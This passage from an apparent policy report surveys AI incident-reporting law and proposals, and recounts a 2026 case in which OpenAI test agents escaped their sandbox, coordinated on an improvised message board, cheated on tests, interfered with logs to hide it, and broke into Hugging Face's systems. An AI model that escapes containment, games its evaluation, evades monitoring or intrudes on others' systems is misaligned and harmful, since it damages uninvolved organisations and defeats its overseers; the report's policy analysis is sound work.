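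It is unclear how far officials had progressed with the AI-ISAC by June 2026. Carnegie Mellon University's article on FLARE-AI mentions federal plans for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse but no AI-ISAC, which is weak evidence that the center was not yet important to people reporting flaws. In the meantime, CERT/CC could publish notes about AI vulnerabilities as it did about others, and developers could voluntarily warn each other.

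### Reports that the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, made some reports compulsory. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They have to report any "critical safety incident", which the act defines as one of four events:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and death or bodily injury results
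- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

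New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defines a critical safety incident the same way as California's law. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final version to 27 March 2026 and describes its reporting deadline as much shorter than California's. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

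| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer knows of an incident or reasonably believes one occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
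| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other cases | National market-surveillance authorities | Not yet applicable |
| EU code of practice (most capable general-purpose models) | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office | Voluntary, for companies that had signed it |

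The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a new clause in Article 75, which deals with general-purpose AI systems, carries over Article 73's incident-reporting deadlines and fines. Such rules are rare among the jurisdictions studied, which do not include the United States or China. Of the study's 105 entries on incident reporting, 78 record that a jurisdiction has no such rule. Australia and the United Kingdom each have more than 40 provisions on general-purpose AI but only two on reporting serious incidents.

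California's law does much more to inform officials than to fix problems. Developers send their reports to the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The reporting section, which CounselStack reproduces, requires the Office of Emergency Services to review them. The office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, but the section does not empower it to inspect a model or order a change, or require it to warn other developers. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The public will learn about them only from anonymised annual summaries, the first due on 1 January 2027.

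The thresholds are a bigger problem. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for when an AI incident needs an international response, applies them to ten cases and compares the results with existing law. It finds that both SB 53 and the EU AI Act mostly require confirmed harm. A developer would know at once that somebody had stolen its model's weights, but might never learn what the thief did with them. By contrast, international health rules require countries to report any case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people fall ill.

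Gomez and colleagues take their wording for SB 53 from the act's section on whistle-blowers, which also counts property damage after a theft of weights. The definition used for reports to the state is narrower, so their criticism applies more strongly to it. Only its clause on deception clearly covers an event that has harmed nobody. The EU code partly fills this gap for companies that signed it, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights.

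Gomez and colleagues also criticise how the AI laws treat harms that are individually small. At its peak, the chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images of people an hour without their consent. Each image might fall well below a legal threshold, although together they did serious harm. EU rules for banks address a similar problem by requiring banks to add up computer failures that have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten cases themselves, so we cannot infer from them how often the AI laws would miss a serious incident, but anyone can check the gaps in the laws' wording.

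### Company response plans

The company whose system has failed does most of the hands-on work, because it controls the model, the logs and its users' accounts. AISIRT could advise the company and bring in experts.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published a response framework for companies' security teams. Hengesbaugh (2026) summarises its advice in *Thought for the week*. Before an incident, a company should list its models, the data they use and the outside tools they can reach, and set out its suppliers' duties in its contracts. During an incident, its AI engineers, security staff and lawyers should work together to contain the failure. Afterwards, they may have to return a model to an earlier version, delete unsafe material from an AI agent's memory, or retrain the model if someone has tampered with its data.

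Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who advises on such plans, adds that companies should decide in advance how to save prompts, outputs and records of an agent's actions, which can disappear quickly. He wrote in October 2026 that not many organisations had updated their plans for AI. His firm may benefit from that claim, but it seems plausible because the field is so new.

Companies did not agree on what counted as an AI incident. The OECD, whose members are governments, had published a definition in 2024, but a company following it would leave out near misses that the AI Incident Database includes. Mayer Brown's *Responding to AI Incidents* (2026) quotes a July 2025 guide from OWASP, a software-security organisation, which stated that no definition was widely accepted and that no authoritative government body had issued one. The second claim is too strong, given the OECD's definition.

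### A proposal for compulsory investigation and repair

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research proposed giving a US government agency much stronger powers. Ortega limited the proposal to frontier systems on public release and to extreme threats, such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over an AI system.

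In the first of the proposal's three phases, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a system. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. For example, the developer might claim that the system cannot help people without security training to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and cite a trial in which novices did no better with the system than without it. An incident would then be "any event which weakens a claim" in the document. If the developer later found an attacker using the system to learn how to break into an electricity substation, it would have to report this even if the attack failed.

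Ortega prefers this test to the OECD's definition of a serious hazard, an event that "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. During an emergency, a company's staff might not know enough about water plants or power grids to judge what is plausible. With a national security case, they would have done much of that thinking beforehand.

The second phase begins when the developer discovers an incident. The developer would have to notify the agency within 24 hours, for instance through an emergency telephone line, and describe what happened and how it responded. The agency would coordinate containment where necessary, perhaps by warning the electricity company and telling the police what it knew about the attacker.

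In the third phase, the agency could investigate the cause and order changes. It could demand documents, logs and access to the model, including some of its internal workings. In Ortega's hypothetical case, an attacker uses an AI system to write deceptive emails to electricity workers. The developer reports this after six hours. Twenty days after the report, with the danger over, the agency starts an investigation and finds that the attacker used a new jailbreak to get past the system's safety filter. It then requires developers, including those not involved in the incident, to test their systems against similar jailbreaks before release.

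Ortega's argument is that nuclear accidents, aviation disasters and escapes of dangerous organisms could kill thousands of people within months, that AI may soon pose threats on the same scale, and that the rules for those fields are therefore good models:

| Part of the proposal | Nuclear power | Aviation | Life sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting events that harmed nobody | In 2024 a plant reported eight hours without working secondary containment, though no meltdown threatened | Airlines report fires in flight and some equipment failures | Laboratories report an organism's escape even if nobody falls ill |
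| Fast notice | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity | Immediately | Within 24 hours |
| Power to investigate | Regulators interview staff and read operating logs | Investigators examine the site and the maintenance records | Inspectors can enter some laboratories without warning |
| Changes after an incident | New fire-safety rules in 1980, after a fire in 1975 | Reinforced cockpit doors after 11 September 2001 | Ortega gives no example |

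These parallels show that companies can operate under such duties, but not how many accidents the duties prevented, and Ortega offers no estimate. Nuclear operators also have clearer triggers, such as an emergency cooling system activating. It is much harder to decide whether one misuse of a model "weakens" a claim that the model cannot meaningfully help an attacker, and Ortega does not specify the standard of evidence.

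The proposal also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer reportable incidents. Ortega admits this and suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on some broad claims. But the agency would then need experts able to judge frontier models, and Ortega does not discuss whether the government could hire them. The proposal also does not settle how hard developers must look for incidents, and because the duty starts with discovery, it is lighter for a company that monitors its users less.

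Aviation is also an inexact precedent for Ortega's plan, under which one agency would both investigate a developer and order it to change its safeguards. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot make rules, which is the Federal Aviation Administration's job. Developers might tell such an agency less than they would tell CERT/CC, which cannot punish them. The counter-argument is that a body without powers has to wait for companies to cooperate, and a developer racing its competitors may not want to.

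Ortega's regime would cover only publicly released systems, so a developer could test or use a more capable model internally without writing a national security case or reporting what went wrong. SB 53 is broader, since its reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use.

### What no body could do by June 2026

If a researcher in June 2026 had found a dangerous jailbreak that worked on several companies' models, CERT/CC and AISIRT could have told the companies and helped them agree on when to publish it, but could not have ordered anyone to fix it. California would not have required a report unless the jailbreak had led to one of the four events listed in its law, and New York's reporting duty had not yet taken effect. None of the bodies that collected reports had the power to seize a developer's logs, question its staff or make other developers apply the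 lessons.

None of these bodies had a complete picture of AI failures. The public databases relied largely on news and volunteers, AISIRT's early cases were under embargo, and California had not yet published its first summary. In Europe, the AI Office was due to gain its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, including the power to demand information and restrict a model.

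## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and its aftermath, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could find and exploit vulnerabilities, and the models looked for the answers to the test problems instead of solving them. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the break-in the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish by themselves.

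OpenAI runs such tests in a "sandbox", which is supposed to have no open connection to the internet. It also switches off some safeguards, because it cannot measure a model's hacking ability if the model refuses to attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a research model that the company never intended to release did most of the hacking. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to customers with full safeguards.

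The models ran as agents, copies that use software tools to work through a task without supervision. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in one evaluation. He said roughly 1,200 of them joined a message board that agents had improvised inside OpenAI's network, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

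Like *WarGames* and the Morris worm, the incident was a non-catastrophic shock, and its known harm was limited. The agents obtained credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that the agents tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

### The alerts before the break-in

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In May, agents that could not complete their tasks inside the sandbox began leaving each other messages on an internal software service. By 26 May some had found a way through that service to the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed part of this activity around the same time.

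On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. The next day responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again early on 8 July.

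The response of 5 July contained the damage, repaired the flaw and told the supplier, as is usual. But it treated the problem as a fault in one service, and OpenAI then restarted the kind of test that had exposed it. The responders of 27 June had already found the message board, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about it or see why it mattered. A report existed inside the company but did not reach the people who could have acted on it. Covino and colleagues also mention media reports that somebody had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to incidents like this one.

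### Who knew what, and when

The two companies' accounts fit together closely enough to give a timeline:

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into its production systems over a weekend | Tests continue |
| Week of 13 July | Detects the intrusion and shuts the agents out | |
| 16 July | Publishes a notice saying that an AI agent system attacked it, but not whose | Learns of the incident by the next day |
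| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | Receives an alert about agents moving through its own network |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacts the company and blocks the test |
| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible |

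Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days after it began, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own models were behind it, and in the meantime had contacted Hugging Face to ask about OpenAI's data. Covino and colleagues say OpenAI found evidence of the escape on 18 or 19 July, but the technical report dates the alert to the 19th.

Hugging Face's notice was probably not decisive, because OpenAI's staff found the credentials while investigating their own alert and would presumably have warned Hugging Face anyway. When the companies shared their findings, Hugging Face said it had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

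In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". That is true of the 19 July alert, but the statement omits those of 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI called its findings preliminary and may not yet have connected the earlier alerts to the break-in. A week later, it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, whose owners it was notifying.

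OpenAI has since extended a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of deception or attempts to get around security. It says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but people had already received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test go on. A new rule seems more important. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

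### Who coordinated the response

No outside body appears to have coordinated the response, and the companies dealt with each other directly. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike, while METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, assessed how the models had behaved. OpenAI's account of its initial response names all of these organizations but no government agency. Neither company's first statement mentions CISA, CERT/CC or AISIRT. The CVE catalogue played a small part, because one of the flaws the agents discovered was later given a CVE number.

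Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said after OpenAI's announcement that he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

Direct contact worked because both companies had security teams and were willing to share evidence. It would have been much less useful to a victim that could not investigate for itself. Hugging Face wanted AI models to help it review more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Its staff then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

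The attackers had therefore been running with reduced safeguards, while full safeguards kept Hugging Face from analysing the attack. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models. An organisation with fewer computers and no such programme might have spent days reading logs by hand. Covino and colleagues want the federal government to arrange access in advance for its own agencies and for operators of critical infrastructure. This would not have covered a company like Hugging Face unless officials counted it as a critical infrastructure operator.

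### Disclosure without a clear duty

OpenAI published a good deal about the incident, but others had to press for it. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding a fuller explanation. At a media round table the day before, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided questions, saying the investigation was still going on. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. The report it eventually published is detailed and includes embarrassing facts, such as the decision of 27 June, but the company chose what to include.

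Covino and colleagues point out that no federal rule requires companies to report incidents involving models they use only internally. Because nobody died and no model weights were stolen, they think the break-in probably also fell below the thresholds in state laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which had not yet taken effect.

California's law may be less clear on this than they suggest. Its clause on models that deceive their developers can apply even when nobody has been hurt, unless the developer designed the test to provoke the deception. Painter testified that the agents spent days hiding their cheating, partly by trying to interfere with logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. A regulator could reasonably argue that the clause applied, and OpenAI could answer that cheating on a test does not show the materially higher risk of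 catastrophe that the clause requires. If OpenAI did report the incident to California, the public would not know, because such reports are confidential.

The research model also fell outside most proposals for oversight. Alejandro Ortega's plan for compulsory investigation applied only to publicly released systems. A federal framework under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. Covino and colleagues want the government to clarify that it applies as soon as a company starts using a model internally. Otherwise, a company can run its most capable model for months before the framework covers it.

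### Senators, states and a lawsuit

Formal inquiries began in September. On the 10th, Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was investigating OpenAI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, Hawley sent the company 16 questions, due by 1 October, and said it was reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported concern in both parties. State attorneys general sent letters and subpoenas. A subpoena is a stronger tool than a senator's letter, which a company can decline to answer.

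Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, where he said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, worried that nobody in government knew how many such incidents had occurred, because companies might never report many of them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots".

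The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked the court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

Prosecutors would find it harder to prove intent than they did with Robert Morris. He had plainly meant to get into other people's computers, which was enough to convict him, but OpenAI's staff do not seem to have intended even that. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, notes that in many of the recent cases no human asked an agent to break into anything or suggested it, so the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may not apply to the developer.

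The US government also proposed an incident-notification mechanism to China in September. It would depend on what each government learns from its own companies. The US government has no general right to be told about a break-in like this one, so it could easily have nothing to pass on.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House turned to the companies before it set up a new body. On 29 September President Trump published an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its safety commitments as voluntary. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes a description of them as morally binding, which amounts to the same thing because nobody can sue a company over a moral obligation.

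Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. This was 75 days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the task force would consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

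The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that it has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI, which would take it to about the middle of February 2027. It began by commissioning a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
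- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
- control of AI models and accountability for them.

According to Gold, the force's job is to study and advise. That may lead to a permanent body, but a temporary committee awaiting a report is not much help to a company that finds AI agents in its network this winter and needs somebody to call.

CISA, the agency that normally helps companies in that position, is not on the task force. Geller (2026) pointed this out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, the day after Trump's announcement. Four weeks later, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, he reported experts' view that the force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. Those operators already know CISA's staff, although the agency has lost almost a third of them.

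Two later changes connected the force more closely to the rest of government. In November the Justice Department set up its own AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement and serve as the department's main link to Clayton's group (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Unlike the Super Intelligence Force, the department can bring cases, although the problem of intent will limit which ones. On 23 November, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would also run the White House's cyber office until the Senate confirmed a national cyber director. The head of the intelligence agencies is thus temporarily responsible for federal policy on both AI and cybersecurity. Congress objected to a similar arrangement in the 1980s, when NSDD-145 gave NSA's director authority over civilian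 computers, though Clayton's new posts give him no comparable powers over other departments.

The Hugging Face incident probably added to the pressure for a task force, but nothing published about the force so far shows that it was the deciding cause. The incident was the main example at the Senate hearing four days before the task force was announced. However, Hawley also spoke there of an accelerating number of AI-related incidents, and the White House had also been negotiating with the companies.

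### Incidents at other developers

Johnson reports that frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others repeatedly hacked into outside systems over six months. METR and others attribute the hacks partly to companies deliberately lowering their technical guardrails during tests, as OpenAI had done.

Covino and colleagues describe a milder case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped its sandbox after a simulated user told it to. The model did not then break into anyone else's systems.

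Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days because they were stealing credentials and running programs on its machines. If an escape harms no outside organisation, only the developer can notice it. Such near misses will often stay unknown until a developer looks for them and publishes what it finds, so Kim's worry about unreported incidents seems well founded. Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask AI companies how often in the past year their internal models acted outside their authorised limits, and how many of those cases the companies disclosed to the government, affected third parties or the public.

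Johnson writes that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report names only two models in the July intrusion, both its own, so Johnson may be combining separate incidents.

### The position in December

The November midterm elections gave Democrats control of the House from January. Geller (2026), in *What to expect from Democrats’ cybersecurity agenda in Congress*, expects them to use that control to examine CISA and AI. At a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised to investigate AI companies over the recent break-ins. Maxwell Frost of Florida argued that companies building models capable of such attacks must also secure the systems they run the models on.

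Lawmakers, witnesses and researchers had by then put forward several ideas. None was law:

| Proposal | Who supports it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, in outline since November | Two House Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah | Make companies publish and enforce safety frameworks and disclose how they automate research, with civil penalties |
| Changes to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Hawley | Make developers criminally liable for hacking by their agents |
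| Strict liability | Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown | Hold companies liable for deaths, injuries or damage to critical infrastructure, whatever they intended |
| Compulsory testing and reporting | Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit | Require tests before release, reports of serious incidents to federal regulators, and access for independent evaluators |
| Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange | Covino and colleagues | Bring AI and cloud companies together to detect and disrupt hostile agents |

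Ohm's rule would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody. Pre-release tests would not have prevented it, because it happened during a test and the main model was never due for release. Plummer's reporting duty could have applied if regulators counted the break-in as serious. The exchange comes closest to incident response, since its members could warn each other during an attack. Companies could also start this form of collective defence without waiting for Congress, and the subcommittee's Republican chair, Nancy Mace, suggested that private organisations might have to take the lead.

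Other Republicans preferred to start with existing laws. Eric Burlison of Missouri wanted to know where those laws fell short, and doubted that a rule that took two or three years to write would still fit the technology. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another non-profit, said the incidents "trace back to human decisions", because people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the tests. He thought the Federal Trade Commission could already act against careless developers. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July support his claim about human decisions. But suing a company for carelessness requires knowing what its staff did, and outsiders learned that mostly from OpenAI.

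The government still has not finished setting up the reporting system that Congress asked for in 2022. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which CISA is responsible for carrying out, is meant to make companies in critical sectors report serious attacks. In *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, White quotes Nick Leiserson's warning that without it the government might hear of attacks only "in some soda straw way". Leiserson also told the hearing that the government had to step in for organisations that could not afford to respond to attacks.

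Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos had similarly asked senators in September for a clearer federal point of contact during attacks. He described an attempt on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system led the attacker towards the controls and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had replaced its default credentials, which many of the 414s' victims had not done in 1983. He said many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.

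Rob Lee, the chief executive of Gaudette's company, is due to testify on 10 December at a House subcommittee hearing on the country's readiness for a major AI incident. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists him with three other witnesses, none of them from CISA or an AI developer.

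## How far the two precedents apply to AI

At the House hearing on 10 December, lawmakers will discuss how to prepare for a major AI incident after several that did limited harm. Officials were in a similar position after *WarGames* and again after the Morris worm, but they responded in very different ways:

| | *WarGames*, 1983 | Morris worm, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the shock | A film, followed two months later by news of the 414s' real break-ins | A program that disabled thousands of computers |
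| Time to a decision | 471 days from the screening to the signing of NSDD-145 | 12 days to an agreement, 34 to the announcement of CERT |
| Time to working capacity | No response team; a policy on sensitive information took another 25 months | A telephone line on the first day; five core staff and over 100 specialists on call by June 1989 |
| Host | The Defense Department, with NSA's director as manager | The Software Engineering Institute, with DARPA's money |
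| Legal basis | A presidential directive | An informal agreement with an existing defence contractor |
| Powers | Setting policy and approving standards for the whole government | None |
| Opposition | The CIA, Congress, civilian agencies, banks and database companies | Some hackers; GAO welcomed it but wanted more |
| What survived | NSA's authority over national security systems; NIST took the rest | CERT/CC, though its alerts became the government's |

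### Why CERT went ahead faster

CERT's planners learned much more from the worm than officials drafting NSDD-145 learned from *WarGames*. Within a week, the people who had fought the worm could list what had gone wrong. For example, sites had shut off the mail that carried the fixes, and nobody could check whether a fix was genuine. The film raised only the question of whether outsiders could get into military computers, and knowing that they could did not tell officials which remedy to choose. They chose to give NSA more authority, which its leaders already wanted, and there is little evidence that the film changed anyone's mind.

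NSDD-145 also met more resistance because it moved authority from some agencies to others. CERT offered help with break-ins at any hour, which no agency was providing, so no agency had an existing role to protect. CERT also needed almost no legal basis. Slayton and Clarke write that DARPA and the institute started with only "a handshake agreement".

The Pentagon's plans after the worm support this explanation. The Department of Defense review team thought that "a few talented people" and the nature of the program had spared the department a major catastrophe. The team wanted a national centre, but this depended on two departments, and the country got none until 2003. DARPA's smaller plan went ahead at once. Both plans were responses to the same worm, so the size of the alarm cannot explain why one succeeded and the other stalled.

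Having a draft ready did not save NSA time. It brought one to the first meeting in August 1983, but the draft reopened an old dispute that took another year to settle. DARPA's plan took days, but it was not entirely improvised, because Clifford Stoll had published its central idea six months before the worm.

### The Berkeley intrusions, 1986–87

*Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes a case that caused alarm but did not produce an institution, which suggests that alarm alone is not enough. In August 1986 an accounting program at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California could not balance its books because somebody had created an account with no billing address. Soon afterwards the National Computer Security Center reported that someone at the laboratory had tried to break into one of the center's machines. Stoll, an astronomer, and his colleagues attached printers to the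 incoming lines and let the intruder carry on so that they could trace him.

Over the next ten months they watched him try about 450 computers, mostly belonging to the military and its contractors, and get into more than 30. He searched their files for words such as "nuclear" and "norad". The trace led through a defence contractor in Virginia to Germany, but his connections were too short for technicians to find the exact telephone. To keep him connected for longer, the laboratory invented documents about missile defence. He spent more than an hour reading them, which gave the technicians time to finish the trace.

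The intrusions were in some ways more serious than the worm. The intruder looked like a spy, and he had entered a computer controlling a medical experiment. Stoll thought the intruder could have severely injured a patient. Yet officials kept telling Stoll, "That's an interesting problem, but it's not our bailiwick." The police took little interest until he could put a figure on the losses. He advised anyone else who found an intruder to try the local police, the FBI, the Secret Service, the Air Force's investigators or the Defense Communications Agency, depending on whose computer it was.

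No new institution followed the break-ins, and one likely reason is that hardly anybody noticed them. Stoll's group kept its investigation secret because the intruder was reading people's email, and only five of the sites the intruder tried contacted the laboratory about it. The break-ins also didn't stop anyone's work, whereas the worm, which stole nothing, stopped work at many universities and laboratories on the same night.

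The intrusions still influenced what came later. In his May 1988 article, Stoll called for a central clearinghouse to receive reports of security problems, judge their importance and send out trustworthy solutions. That November he spoke at the post-mortem on the worm. The National Computer Security Center recorded the meeting's first recommendation as a coordination centre that would also serve as a "clearinghouse". Stoll's experience probably helped to shape the plan, but nothing like it was funded until the worm showed the need.

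### The Christmas Tree program, December 1987

A year before the Morris worm, another program spread through large networks and overloaded them. It arrived by email as a Christmas greeting. When the recipient ran it, it drew a tree on the screen and sent copies of itself to the recipient's correspondents. It was not strictly a worm, because it needed people to run it. *Merry christma* (Capek, Chess and colleagues, 2003) nevertheless calls it one, and describes it clogging the mainframes of companies and universities around the world.

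According to the security company Kaspersky, somebody released it on 9 December from a West German university. It spread from European and American academic networks into IBM's internal network. Steve White, who worked at IBM, recalled in TIME that a warning over the loudspeakers came too late and the company's mail system crashed.

The Christmas Tree program had much in common with the Morris worm, including its university origin and the accidental-looking overload, but it didn't lead to a public response team. Even IBM's move into selling antivirus software seems to have had another cause, since Kaspersky attributes it to a virus called Cascade that struck IBM's Belgian office in 1988. Sophos, another security company, later published a recollection that Christmas Tree should have been "a warning shot", but that people thought it was "a little bit of a flash in the pan" until the Morris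 worm.

Ownership may explain the difference. IBM could clean up its own network and give orders to its own staff, but no one had that authority over the internet, so its users needed help from outside their own organisations.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

*WarGames* and the Morris worm are famous partly because institutions followed them, which makes them a poor guide to how often shocks lead to institutions. A rough count shows the problem. Between 1983 and 1988 the people responsible for American networks had at least seven occasions for alarm:

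- *WarGames*
- the 414s
- the Berkeley intrusions
- about 130 break-ins on a NASA research network, also from West Germany, which Stoll mentions
- the Christmas Tree program
- the virus hoax of May 1988
- the Morris worm.

Of the seven cases, only the worm led directly to a response team. The cases are not a random sample, so one in seven is not a reliable rate. The true rate is probably lower, because incidents that produced no institution are less likely to have a written history. Stoll suspected that his intruder differed from others mainly because somebody had noticed him and written everything down.

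There is also an opposite bias, because people looking for shocks will overlook institutions that were created without one. No single event prompted the opening of the DoD Computer Security Center in 1981 or the AISIRT in 2023. Shocks were therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for creating an institution.

Selection bias undermines predictions about AI based on CERT, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that the worm led to CERT's creation. That evidence comes from memos written within days of the worm, and it would be just as strong if every other shock had produced nothing.

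The failures are more useful for that purpose, because they suggest what was special about the worm. It interrupted many organisations at once, no single owner could deal with it, and DARPA had money to spend and two of its managers directly involved in the response. The Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, interrupted few people's work, the two companies dealt with it themselves, and no government agency seems to have been closely involved. In those respects it looks more like the Berkeley intrusions than the worm, although it has had far more publicity than they did at the time.

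### The Morris worm in the debates of 2026

Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at NSA, made the best-known comparison to the Morris worm at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026) reports that he called the incident a "watershed moment" and said he had to go back to the worm to find an equivalent effect on how people would think about their infrastructure. He admitted he had been wrong to expect language models to help hackers mainly with tasks like writing convincing emails.

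Joyce was predicting how defenders would have to change. The Morris worm's reputation comes partly from what people built after it, and in August 2026 nobody could know what they would build after Hugging Face.

Two days earlier, the security writer Bruce Schneier had asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, since the Morris worm "was also an experiment that escaped the lab". The two cases differ in intent, because Morris meant to get into other people's computers, while OpenAI was trying, though badly, to contain its models.

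The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) comes closest to an argument about institutions. Its title refers to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that complicated and closely connected systems will have serious accidents however well people manage them. Perrow thought society might therefore have to redesign or abandon some technologies. The essay argues that society can also decide that an accident is less of a burden than rebuilding the technology, and learn from the accident.

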